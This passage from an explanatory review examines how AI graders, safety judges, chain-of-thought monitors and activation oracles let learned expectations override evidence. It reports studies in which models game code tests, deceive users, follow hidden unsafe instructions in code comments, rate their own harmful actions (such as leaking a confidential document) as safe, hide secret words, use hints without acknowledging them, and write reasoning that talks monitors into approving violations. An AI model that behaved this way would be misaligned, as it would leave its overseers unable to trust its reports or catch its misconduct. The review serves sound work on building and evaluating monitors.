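After the praise, the rating for "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6, and the rating for a strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. After the criticism, "Soriel Anvik is a criminal" rose from 1 to 7, and "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" fell from 7 to 1. On average, ratings changed by only about 1.0 to 1.7 points. The averages are a better guide than these examples because individual ratings were erratic even before training. The untrained model gave one bare compliment a 1 and another a 7.

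The experiment is good evidence that training a model to believe something can change how it rates arguments about it. Zahraei and colleagues also conclude that the models are not sensibly tracking the truth, but a model that rated arguments by their apparent truth would behave the same way once it believed the documents. The training was unusually repetitive, with 40 passes through the favourable documents and up to 500 through the critical ones, so ordinary training may have a weaker effect.

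The study also measured the bias at three successive stages of Tulu 3's training: supervised fine-tuning of a pretrained model on example responses, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

| Stage of Tulu 3 training | Score difference, harmful claims | Score difference, misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.97 | 2.44 |
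| DPO | 2.44 | 3.29 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.38 | 3.14 |

Zahraei and colleagues say DPO amplified the bias, and the figures for Tulu support this. However, most of the bias was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and some may come from pretraining, since the comparison does not include the pretrained model. The researchers suspect the training data rather than the DPO method. Testing this would require applying DPO to different data.

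The bias also appeared in other tasks, but a single score per model would be misleading because the difference between models depended on the task. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had similar bias rates, 89% and 90%, when fact-checking misinformation against a supplied document. But when they rated well-written essays, Gemma deducted 3.40 points for an unwelcome conclusion and Llama only 0.24.

### Changing the definition of safety

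Companies also use graders to decide whether requests to a chatbot are safe, but definitions of safety differ between products. A newspaper's writing assistant may need to discuss violence that a children's app should block. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 graders would adapt. They distinguish *context-sensitivity*, which is how often a verdict changes when the grader gets new information about a request, from *steerability*, which is how often it changes when the definition of safety changes.

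The test of new information used 194 English requests containing slang or references from after July 2024. "Learn Chinese", for example, had become an insult for athletes who play badly, implying that they will end up in a Chinese league. Adding a short explanation of each term raised the graders' average F1 score, a measure of accuracy in finding unsafe requests, by 0.06, or about 10%. In a second set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, explanations did not consistently help, probably because most graders already knew the terms.

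Graders changed their verdicts more often when a request contained rare words. Alloula and colleagues conclude that graders use new information mainly when their priors are weak. Graders that give new information its full weight could show the same pattern. Suppose an explanation favours "unsafe" by 2 on the logarithmic scale used for the horse pictures. A grader that leans towards "safe" by 0.5, because it does not know the word, should change its verdict, but one that leans towards "safe" by 4 should not. Many verdicts were also already right, so graders had no reason to change them.

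A new definition of unsafe content is different because it sets the standard, so the grader has nothing to weigh it against. The original definition covered five categories, including self-harm and sexual content, and treated neutral information about them as safe. One variant made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. The other made any mention of the five categories unsafe, so the graders should have marked even a request for self-harm support resources as unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the graders changed about 5% of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15%.

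Removing the definition gave a similar result. The graders' accuracy stayed within about 0.02 of what it was with the original definition. The variants showed that the graders had been relying largely on the idea of safety they had learned in training, which was harmless while the definition agreed with it.

Poor instruction-following is again a possible explanation. Alloula and colleagues tested it with an absurd definition under which only ball sports are unsafe. Most graders applied this definition to texts about sport with more than 95% accuracy. Most also followed it when it required them to mark harmful requests as safe, but the Claude models, the small model Tiny Aya and NVIDIA's safety grader Nemotron got at least 15% of these requests wrong. The graders could therefore follow an unfamiliar rule, but had the most trouble when it overlapped with the categories they had learned to treat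 as dangerous.

The word "unsafe" seems to contribute. When the researchers removed all mention of safety and asked for "category 1" or "category 2" instead, the graders changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the variants. The new prompt also spelled out the rule for each topic, which may have helped, although accuracy under the original definition hardly changed (68.1% against 67.2%).

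More changes did not always make the verdicts more accurate. On the multilingual requests, accuracy under the first variant rose from 57.5% to 68.1% with the neutral labels. But when the graders judged chatbots' replies as well as the requests, accuracy under the second variant fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, no better than guessing.

Some resistance to new definitions may be deliberate. If a safety grader accepted any definition in its prompt, an attacker who could alter the prompt could get harmful requests approved. That risk is a good reason to control who can edit the definition, but resistance doesn't help a company that has legitimately written its own policy and gets verdicts based on someone else's. The company also can't rely on agreement with human labels to choose a suitable grader, because Alloula and colleagues found no significant correlation between accuracy and steerability.

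## Monitors that misread another model's reasoning and actions

Monitors judge whether another model's reasoning and actions show misconduct, usually without the answer key that a grader can use. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that early monitors caught models that subverted the tests for their code, deceived users or gave up on hard problems.

Researchers have since documented three kinds of error. Monitors flag innocent reasoning as misconduct. They rate their own harmful or faulty actions too favourably. They also approve violations after reading the reasoning behind them, even when they would have caught them from the answer alone. A prior could plausibly explain the false accusations, but it explains the other two errors less well.

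### What a monitor receives and decides

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a monitor by which parts of the record it sees, when it gives a judgement, and how it scores suspicion (in their tests, from 1 to 10). The operator sets a threshold, and any score at or above it raises a flag. A *missed case* is misconduct that the monitor does not flag, and a *false alarm* is a flag on a harmless record. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but causes more false alarms.

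False alarms are a serious problem because misconduct is rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 records contain misconduct. A monitor that catches nine of them and flags 10% of the harmless records, the highest false alarm rate that Pramod and colleagues allow, produces 999 false alarms.

A monitor whose prior for misconduct is too high flags more records, both those that contain misconduct and those that don't. A monitor with a low flagging threshold does the same, so a high false-alarm rate does not show that the prior is at fault.

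Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured both kinds of error on 237 solutions to hard physics problems. Three leading models wrote the solutions in numbered steps. Physicists and language models checked them separately, and the lead author settled disagreements. This process found errors in 107 solutions and none in the other 130. The errors are mistakes rather than misconduct, but the monitor's task is similar because it must decide whether written reasoning is sound. The table shows results for five of the eight monitors when they were not given the correct answer.

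| Monitor | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.8% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.4% | 62.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 57.4% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1% | 17.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 27.4% | 3.9% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed very few flawed solutions because it flagged 94.5% of all solutions. Its confidence ratings separated flawed solutions from sound ones no better than chance, so its flags probably reflect a general expectation of errors more than the content of the solutions.

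### Misconduct read into innocent reasoning

In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave six open-weight models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and ethics, with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The eight kinds of hint included a professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and code that accepted only one option. A monitor, usually Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then read the reasoning and the answer. Its prompt listed signs of misconduct, such as relying on metadata or someone's authority.

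In one reported monitoring failure, the metadata gave the answer as C. The model wrote that its own analysis pointed to B, considered that the metadata might be wrong, and kept B. The monitor wrongly reported that the model had relied on the metadata. In another case, the code accepted only C, but the model worked through the question and correctly answered D. The monitor, GPT-4o mini, treated this disagreement with the code as part of the evidence of misconduct. In a third case, a monitor flagged a model for "circular thinking" because it had hesitated over a chemistry problem.

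The metadata case looks most like prior dominance, because the reasoning shows the opposite of what the monitor reported. The monitor may have expected a model that discusses a hint to have used it. However, the monitor's prompt listed reliance on metadata as a warning sign, so this expectation may have come from the prompt rather than from training.

Yang and colleagues report average false-alarm rates of 31–59% across the six models and missed-case rates of 1–4%. For Qwen3-14B, the figures are 54.70% and 2.28%. The researchers calculated these rates without counting actual errors. For the false-alarm rate, they multiplied the share of responses that the monitor flagged by the share in which the model kept its original answer, as if the two were unrelated. Even a perfect monitor would do badly on this measure. If a model followed the hint in 25% of cases and the monitor flagged exactly those,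 the false-alarm and missed-case rates would each come out at 19% (0.25 × 0.75), although both should be zero.

The monitor still seems to have flagged far too many responses. A product of 54.70% implies that it flagged at least that share of Qwen3-14B's responses, but the models switched to the suggested answer in only about 20–27% of cases. When other monitors were given the same prompt, GPT-4o mini raised the most false alarms, while GPT-5-nano raised few but missed more misconduct.

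A removal test would help show whether a prior is responsible. Researchers would give the monitor reasoning about the same questions without hints, so that there is no hint to misuse, and measure how much misconduct it still reports.

In a related test, Pramod and colleagues took conversations in which an agent went along with a harmful request and replaced the agent's first harmful step with a refusal. With most of the underlying models, monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these conversations, well above the 10% limit for harmless records. Some of the flags may have come before the refusal, since the monitors often objected to earlier preparatory steps.

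Another monitor, instructed to judge the intent behind the whole conversation, gave the refusal message a suspicion score of 8.0–9.3 with all but one underlying model. The monitor was roughly following its instructions, because the user's request was harmful. The score is an error if the operator wants to catch harmful agents rather than harmful users.

Yeadon and colleagues provide stronger evidence that an expectation can make monitors flag sound solutions. They took 50 such solutions and told seven monitors that a different, incorrect answer was known to be correct. This raised the share of solutions that the monitors flagged by 58 percentage points. In 82.9% of the 199 new flags, the monitor placed the supposed error in an intermediate step instead of the conclusion.

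A monitor that accepts the supplied answer can reasonably infer that the solution contains an error somewhere. But that doesn't justify flagging a particular step that is sound, so the monitor seems to have found a fault because it expected one. This expectation came from the prompt, so the result is not evidence of a prior learned in training.

### Higher ratings for the monitor's own actions

Developers often ask an agent to check its own work, such as code it has just written. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge their own actions fairly. In the baseline, the model rated an action presented in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it rated the action either in the same response that produced it or in reply to a user's follow-up message.

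The actions included code patches for real software problems, patches written by following unsafe instructions hidden in code comments, and what agents did with a computer or an email account. The researchers also ran simpler tests with multiple-choice questions and ethical dilemmas.

In the baseline ratings of GPT-5's patches, a randomly chosen patch that passed the software's tests got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one 99% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure fell to 89% when GPT-5 rated its own patches in the same response, and to 92% when it rated them in answer to a follow-up question.

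In one of the settings with unsafe patches, models were five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as their own work. In the email scenario, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but 0 when the disclosure was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

The bias was strongest when models rated actions they had just produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, the figure stayed at 99%, even though the conversation presented the patches as Sonnet's own work. Developers who test a monitor only on other models' actions may therefore overestimate how well it will check its own.

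Ratings also shifted in 200 computer-use scenarios that the models had not produced themselves. But when the researchers presented other people's essays as the models' own, seven of the ten models rated them as more harmful on average, rather than less.

When Khullar and colleagues changed only the stated author of a patch in the baseline prompt, the average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the 10-point scale. This is evidence against one possible cause, that models expect their own work to be good. If they did, telling a model that it wrote a patch should improve its rating.

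The pattern of errors also counts against this explanation. A general belief in one's own competence would raise all the ratings by about the same amount. That would leave the order of the patches unchanged, and the 99% figure depends only on the order. But the ratings of failing patches rose more than those of passing ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because patches that already had high ratings had little room to rise.

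Another possible cause is that language models learn to continue conversations coherently, and a response that condemns an action is inconsistent with one that has just carried it out. This would explain why the action's position in the conversation matters more than a statement about who wrote it, but not why another model's patch in the same position has so little effect. Perhaps the tendency to stay consistent is strong only when the text resembles what the model would have written itself.

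The same model often recognised the problem in a new conversation, so an inability to recognise it cannot explain the results. Too little reasoning is also an unlikely cause, because giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce the bias.

A tendency to stay consistent fits the results better than a belief in competence, although Khullar and colleagues did not examine what happens inside the models. If consistency is the cause, the bias resembles prior dominance but is not an instance of it, because an earlier part of the conversation, rather than an expectation, outweighs the evidence. The tests used short exchanges, so the effect could be stronger or weaker in long agent sessions.

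### Labels about who wrote the code

Statements about who wrote something can have a larger effect when they concern the writer's expertise. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code contained a security flaw, attributing the same code to either an experienced security engineer or a newly hired junior developer.

On 435 pairs of flawed and harmless C and C++ code, the five open-weight models detected 13–24 percentage points more of the flaws when the label named the junior developer. The three closed models changed much less. GPT-5.2's detection rate fell by 4 points, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose by 4 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's hardly changed.

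False alarms rose by nearly as much as detections. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the label makes a model more willing to flag code without improving its ability to find flaws. They see this as a bias, because closer inspection of harmless code should not produce more flags.

However, a reasonable prior would have the same effect. If junior developers' code generally contained more flaws, a reviewer who accounted for this would flag more of their code, both flawed and harmless. The test cannot show whether such a prior would be accurate, because the researchers assigned the labels themselves and flaws were equally common under both labels.

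The reasons models gave are better evidence that the label did not make them read more carefully. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 flagged flawed code only when the label named the security expert. It identified the actual flaw in two, was partly right in two, and reported the wrong flaw in five.

The models were also poor at the task. Half of the samples were flawed, and only 49–55% of the samples the models flagged were flawed, so flagging at random would have been about as accurate. When a model finds so little evidence in the code, even a weak label can determine its verdict. A reviewer that can reliably find the flaws might be much less sensitive to the label.

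### Approving a violation after reading the reasoning

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, trained five copies of Llama 3 8B to behave in different ways and then instructed each to do the opposite of what it had learned. One learned to comply with harmful requests and was then told to avoid harm. The others each learned to recommend either a safe option, a risky one, an immediate reward or a delayed one.

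Over ten rounds of training, the models broke these instructions more often, and their reasoning increasingly justified the violations and played down the conflict with the instructions. Howe and Carroll call this *motivated reasoning*, in which the model argues towards a conclusion it already favours.

The original Llama 3 8B acted as the monitor. It judged whether each answer followed the instructions, once with the reasoning and once without. In all five settings, the monitor caught some violations when it saw only the instructions and the answer, but approved them when it also saw the reasoning. The number of these cases grew over training.

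Later rounds produced more violations, so some of that growth would be expected even if the monitor had not become easier to mislead. The count also leaves out violations that the monitor caught only after reading the reasoning, so it does not show whether the reasoning made the monitor worse overall. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once.

A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake on at most two of about 60 answers. In one case, a model had been told to choose the greatest long-term benefit but recommended the immediate reward, and Gemini accepted its justification.

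Motivated reasoning can accurately record how the model reached its answer. The monitor was also given all the evidence it needed, both the instructions and the answer that broke them, so these errors are misreadings.

These errors are close to the opposite of prior dominance, because the monitor trusts one part of its input too much. Suppose the answer contributes +3 in favour of a violation, on the logarithmic scale used for the horse pictures. Models that break their instructions may justify themselves as readily as models that obey, so the justification should contribute about 0. If the monitor counts it as −4, the sum is −1 and the monitor approves the answer. A prior could still be involved if the monitor has learned to expect honest explanations, but the experiment does not test this.

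Yeadon and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave monitors 82 flawed solutions with wrong final answers and told the monitors that each solution's answer was known to be correct. The share of solutions the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they received the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they received no answer.

In 177 cases, a monitor found the exact first error when it was given no answer. When given the false answer, the monitors approved the solution in 98 of those cases, compared with two when given the true answer. More capable monitors were affected too. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the flawed solutions without an answer but only 19% with the false one.

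Yeadon and colleagues point out that it can be rational to rely on an answer one has been told is correct. In their data, all 83 solutions with a wrong final answer contained an error, compared with 24 of the 154 with a correct one. But the prompt also warned that a correct answer does not guarantee sound reasoning, and the faulty step was still in the solution given to the monitors. Unlike a grader's answer key, the answer was only evidence about whether the reasoning was sound.

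*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that graders that assess web agents can also give more weight to an agent's account of its progress than to the recorded screens. However, withholding the reasoning from monitors would have a drawback, because OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs.

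### When the reasoning never contained the evidence

A monitor can also miss misconduct because the reasoning text gives no sign of it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats whether the reasoning is readable and faithful as a separate question from whether a monitor can use it to detect harmful behaviour. If a model leaves the real reason for its answer out of the text, a monitor will not find it by reading more carefully.

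Yang and colleagues estimate that their models switched to the suggested wrong answer without acknowledging the hint in 16–23% of cases. They again multiplied two average rates, which can overstate the rate. Their method counts an acknowledgement only if the hint contributed to the answer, so for a model that followed the hint in 25% of cases and always said so, the estimate would be 19% (25% × 75%) instead of zero.

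It is difficult to know how much misconduct monitors miss for either reason. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, revised a monitor that detects cheating several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified, but it still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure how many cases its monitoring misses in open-ended real use.

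When a monitor is found to have missed misconduct, a careful human reader can help identify the cause by checking the model's reasoning. If the reader finds signs of misconduct there, the monitor misread it. If not, the text probably never contained the evidence, and a monitor would have needed another source, such as the log of actions or the model's activations.

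## Tools that put a model's internal activations into words

Activations can contain information that never appears in a model's output, and activation verbalisers are meant to put that information into words. It is hard to tell which parts of a verbaliser's description come from the activations and which parts it would have produced without them.

### How a verbaliser produces an answer

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces one vector (a list of several thousand numbers) for every token. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a kind of verbaliser that answers questions about these vectors.

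The model under study, called the *target*, first reads a prompt, such as a film review, and the user records its vectors at one layer. The user then writes a prompt for the oracle with one placeholder token per recorded vector, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" While the oracle processes this prompt, the software changes its vector at each placeholder:

new vector = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

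Here *h* is the oracle's own vector, *v* is the recorded one, and the bars denote length. The formula rescales *v* to the length of *h*, so only the direction of *v* affects the result. The oracle then writes its answer as usual.

The oracle is a copy of the target model that has been trained further. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the recorded vectors.

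A verbaliser's correct answer can come from the target's activations or from the verbaliser's own knowledge. Suppose the target reads "United States" and the verbaliser, asked about the currency, answers "dollar". The target may have recalled the currency, in which case its activations contain it. Or the activations may contain only the country's name, and the verbaliser supplied the currency from knowledge stored in its own weights. Only the first case gives the user information about the target that the prompt did not already show, which Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call *privileged information* in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

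Wrong answers are also harder to interpret than in the other cases. A person can see the fifth leg in an edited picture but can't tell by looking at a vector whether it contains a currency. The fact may be missing from the activations, or present in a form that the verbaliser cannot read. The error is prior dominance only if the verbaliser could read the fact and still gave the answer it expected.

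### What a model can answer from the text alone

Li and colleagues tested two older verbalisers, Patchscopes and Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT). Patchscopes inserts a single vector into a model that has had no special training. LIT inserts the vectors for all the tokens into a model trained to answer questions about them. They compared both with an ordinary copy of the same model that received the original text instead of activations.

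They also trained a separate model to rebuild the text from the activations and had the ordinary model answer from the rebuilt text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when Llama 3.1 8B was both target and verbaliser.

| Question | LIT | Patchscopes | Original text | Rebuilt text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79 | 31 | 82 | 82 |
| Country a dish comes from | 45 | 21 | 58 | 59 |
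| Position an athlete plays | 66 | 41 | 59 | 58 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 84 | 73 | 76 | 76 |
| Company behind a product | 67 | 32 | 67 | 68 |
| Constellation of a star | 41 | 28 | 43 | 42 |
| Average | 64 | 38 | 64 | 64 |

None of the six tasks can therefore show that a verbaliser conveys privileged information. LIT did better than the text-only model on the two questions about athletes, but the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens of an answer, which favours a model trained to answer briefly. Patchscopes did worst, even though it had one attempt for each layer of the verbaliser and was marked correct if any attempt was right.

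LIT must still have used the activations, at least to identify the country or athlete the text mentions. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral 8B to read Llama's activations, its accuracy on the same tasks was between 0% and 20%. A verbaliser that cannot read the activations evidently does badly on these tasks, whereas LIT scored higher with matching models.

### Facts about invented people

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained target models on facts about fictional people, such as their country and favourite food. In one version, the facts fitted the stereotypes that the names suggest. A second version shuffled the facts among the people, and a third used made-up names and facts.

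LIT named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and never in the third. When the verbaliser was given activations from the target model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original stereotypes better than they matched those facts.

The activations may have contained little or no information about these facts for any verbaliser to read, so this may not be prior dominance, although it looks like it. A model can store a fact in its weights without recalling it when its activations are recorded. The researchers trained a simple classifier to find such facts in the activations, and it was right about 25% of the time on average. Guessing would score at least 10%, because each question had at most ten possible answers.

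Li and colleagues got clearer evidence from a reversed experiment, in which they trained the verbaliser on the made-up facts and took activations from a target that had never learned them. LIT still gave the "right" answer 27% of the time on average and Patchscopes 37%, compared with 24% and 35% when the target had learned the facts too. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but whether the target had learned the facts made no visible difference, and a user would have wrongly concluded that it had.

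### Secret words and the off-topic control

A better test uses information that the target model relies on but that never appears in the text. Researchers train the target to give hints about a secret word without saying it, then ask the oracle for the word. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle gave the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that uses the model's internals.

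Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, ran the test with 20 secret words and four oracles. They recorded the activations before the target had written anything, so there were no hints for the oracles to rebuild. Without the activations, an oracle would get the same input for all 20 words and could be right at most 5% of the time. The oracles were right 22–43% of the time, so they do read some information about the secret word from the activations.

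Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, added a negative control. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). *Cooperative* targets give hints, while *strict* targets also learn to refuse attempts to extract the word. The researchers recorded activations during the target's reply in five conditions:

- the user asks for a hint
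- the user tries to trick the target into revealing the word
- the user asks for a hint, but the reply is a fixed neutral text such as "I understand."
- the user asks the target to think about the word silently
- the user asks something unrelated, such as 15 times 27

If an oracle named the secret word in the last condition, Bersia and Gaintseva would take it as a sign of guessing or prior bias. The table shows how often, in per cent, three kinds of oracle named the word, averaged over the five words. The *base* oracle was trained on the original model's activations. The second was trained on activations from a target hiding a different word, and the third on activations from a target hiding the same word.

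| Condition | Cooperative: base | Different word | Same word | Strict: base | Different word | Same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | 94 | 71 | 35 | 44 | 39 | 37 |
| Trick | 74 | 50 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral reply | 68 | 4 | <1 | 2 | 2 | <1 |
| Silent thought | 82 | 51 | 18 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bersia and Gaintseva present 94%, 71% and 35% as averages over all conditions, but these figures match the hint condition alone. The averages for cooperative targets across all five conditions are 64%, 35% and 14%.

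The zeros in the last row show that the oracle does not name the right word regardless of what the target is doing. They are weaker evidence against guessing in general, because a random guess from the whole vocabulary would almost never be "leaf". A correct answer would not have proved guessing either, because some trace of the word could remain in the activations even during arithmetic. A simple classifier could tell which word a target was hiding from its activations on unrelated prompts, with at least 98% accuracy, though it may have recognised the individual model rather than the word.

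Counting how often a verbaliser names the wrong word is a more direct check. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for one model family, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models that were hiding other words. At that rate, a verbaliser will often seem to have found "book" when it is the hidden word.

The neutral replies are the best evidence in the table that an oracle reads the word from the activations. In the hint condition, an oracle could reconstruct the hint from the activations and work out the word from that. The reply "I understand." contains no clue, but the base oracle still found the cooperative targets' words 68% of the time.

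### Oracles that stop reporting a word

The oracles that did worst at reading a target were those trained on a target with the same secret word. The failure is specific to that word. When one target was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" an average probability of 1% and "moon" 24%, while the base oracle gave them 6% and 32%.

The information seems to have reached the oracle. A classifier trained on the oracle's internal states identified the word about 93% of the time in the hint condition, although it too may have recognised individual targets. Switching off the oracle's additional training in layers 18 to 23 of 36 made the correct word 1.5 to 3 times as probable, which is stronger evidence. So the word was available, but something the oracle had learned kept it out of the answer. This result fits prior dominance better than the zero scores for made-up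 people do.

This may be because the secret left a trace in the activations throughout training but never helped to answer the training questions, so an oracle could learn to ignore it. Mixing ordinary chat into the target's training data reduced the problem. When chat made up half of the data, the base oracle found the cooperative targets' words 78% of the time in the hint condition, and the oracles trained on the same word found them 66% of the time.

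### Training oracles to guess less

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trace some of the guessing to the training questions. Questions in an older dataset were often about details of a prompt that the activations may not contain, and an oracle that must answer anyway learns to make something up. For the replacement dataset, a language model split a target model's chain of thought in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations on that part.

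On the researchers' benchmark, where 0 is chance, the new dataset raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. They also trained on text that the target had written itself, supplied activations from five layers instead of one, and doubled the strength of the inserted vectors. Together, the four changes raised the score to 0.435.

With the changes, a separate score for avoiding invented details rose from 68.8% to 84.6%, and a score for giving specific rather than vague answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues nevertheless call the capability gains marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

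The stronger insertion raised the score for avoiding invented details from about 79% to 85%. The researchers suspect that language models tend to spread weight fairly evenly over their input, so a few placeholder tokens rarely determine the answer. Doubling the inserted signal would counteract this, much as raising *a*, the weight on the evidence, would.

Some oracles also tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether the target was flattering the user, the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, no better than chance. But when a case with flattery was compared with a case without it, the oracle gave "Yes" a higher probability relative to "No" for the flattering case 83% of the time. Comparing these probabilities therefore recovers information that is missing from the written answer, because the evidence raised the probability of "Yes" but not enough to overcome the bias towards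 "No".

### Finding out which answers to trust

Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence, using 6,000 questions per oracle. The table covers three of them: asking the oracle for a number from 0 to 100, sampling 20 answers and counting how many agree, and *forced choice*, which scores each of the 20 candidate words directly. The last three columns show how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%.

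| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, forced choice | Stated number | Agreement | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 52% | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 40% | 85% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 50% | 72% | 92% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 53% | 89% | 96% |

The stated number is useless because it is almost always high. Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" practically every time.

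Most wrong free-text answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password", often copied from the question to the oracle. On those same questions, the oracle chose the right word a third to half of the time under forced choice. It had picked up some information about the right word but gave a more predictable one in free text. Forced choice rules out those predictable words, but it requires a list of possible answers, which someone looking for an unknown hidden goal will not have.

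Filtering answers by agreement between samples works without a list. In Bauer and colleagues' secret-word test, 46.6% of single answers were right. Keeping an answer only when at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but it left answers for 19.4% of the questions and discarded more than half of the correct answers.

Agreement between repeated samples can also fail as a check when the oracle is confidently wrong. In Bersia and Gaintseva's trick condition with strict targets, the specially trained oracles never found the secret and put nearly all their probability on one word, so repeated samples would mostly have agreed on the same wrong answer.

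### Rebuilding the text before answering

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses separate models to read an activation and to answer questions about it. The first reconstructs the target model's input text from a single activation vector, without being given any question. The second answers using only the reconstructed text, which a user can inspect.

The researchers first trained the rebuilding model to reproduce texts, then used direct preference optimisation to favour versions that preserved the meaning, details, names and numbers. When Qwen3-4B rebuilt texts from Llama 3.1 8B's activations, this second stage raised the average score for questions about gist and detail from 0.389 to 0.624, compared with 0.492 for the best earlier tool. For Mistral-Small-24B's activations, the score rose from 0.411 to 0.638, compared with 0.516 for the best earlier tool.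 One model can therefore read another's activations if a trained component translates between them, so Ministral's failure with Llama's activations was not inevitable.

On 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, three tools trained to answer questions invented a patient name 87–99% of the time, compared with 10% for the new method. The new method's rate was already 6% before preference training, so the low rate comes from the earlier step of rebuilding the text. The method mostly left names out, and gave the correct name only 3% of the time.

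Preference training also increased repetition and reduced accuracy on the patient's sex from 96% to 70%, the same as for a model with no information about the patient. A missing detail does not prove that the activations lacked it, because the rebuilding model may have failed to read it. The method aims to recover the input text, which users often already have, so it does not solve the problem of finding privileged information.

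### Descriptions that must reproduce the activations

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. One describes an activation vector in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction points in nearly the same direction as the original, so a description that ignored the activations would earn little reward.

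A good reconstruction does not show that every claim in the description is true. If a description gets the topic right but adds a false date, the second model may reconstruct the vector from the topic and ignore the date. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) notes the developers' own warning that nothing in the objective forces descriptions to be faithful. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that the descriptions make demonstrably false claims about the target's input, and that further training does not make these claims less frequent.

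Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, extended the method so that it makes fewer false claims and can use several layers and token positions. They tested whether the descriptions could reveal hidden knowledge, detect that a hint had misled the target model, and expose a silent fabrication. The descriptions improved on all these tests early in training, but got worse on some of them with longer training.

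## Assistants that refuse to believe the current date

The knowledge an assistant gains in training is always somewhat out of date, but the conversation often contains newer evidence, such as a date in the instructions, a news article or web search results. Some assistants have insisted, despite such evidence, that a past year is the present or that a recent event never happened. These errors are easier to check than claims about what an activation vector contains.

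### Genuine evidence called fake

On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025) reports that the model insisted it was 2024, the last year its pretraining data covered. When Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of search results, the model accused him of trying to trick it, called the material fabricated and pointed to supposed signs of AI manipulation.

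Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once he did, it checked the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

The articles and screenshots in the input clearly supported 2025, so the model's refusal to believe the date looks like prior dominance. However, the user supplied all of them and could have forged them, which limits how far they should move a belief, as with edited photographs of horses. The user did not control the search results, so it was reasonable for the model to trust those more.

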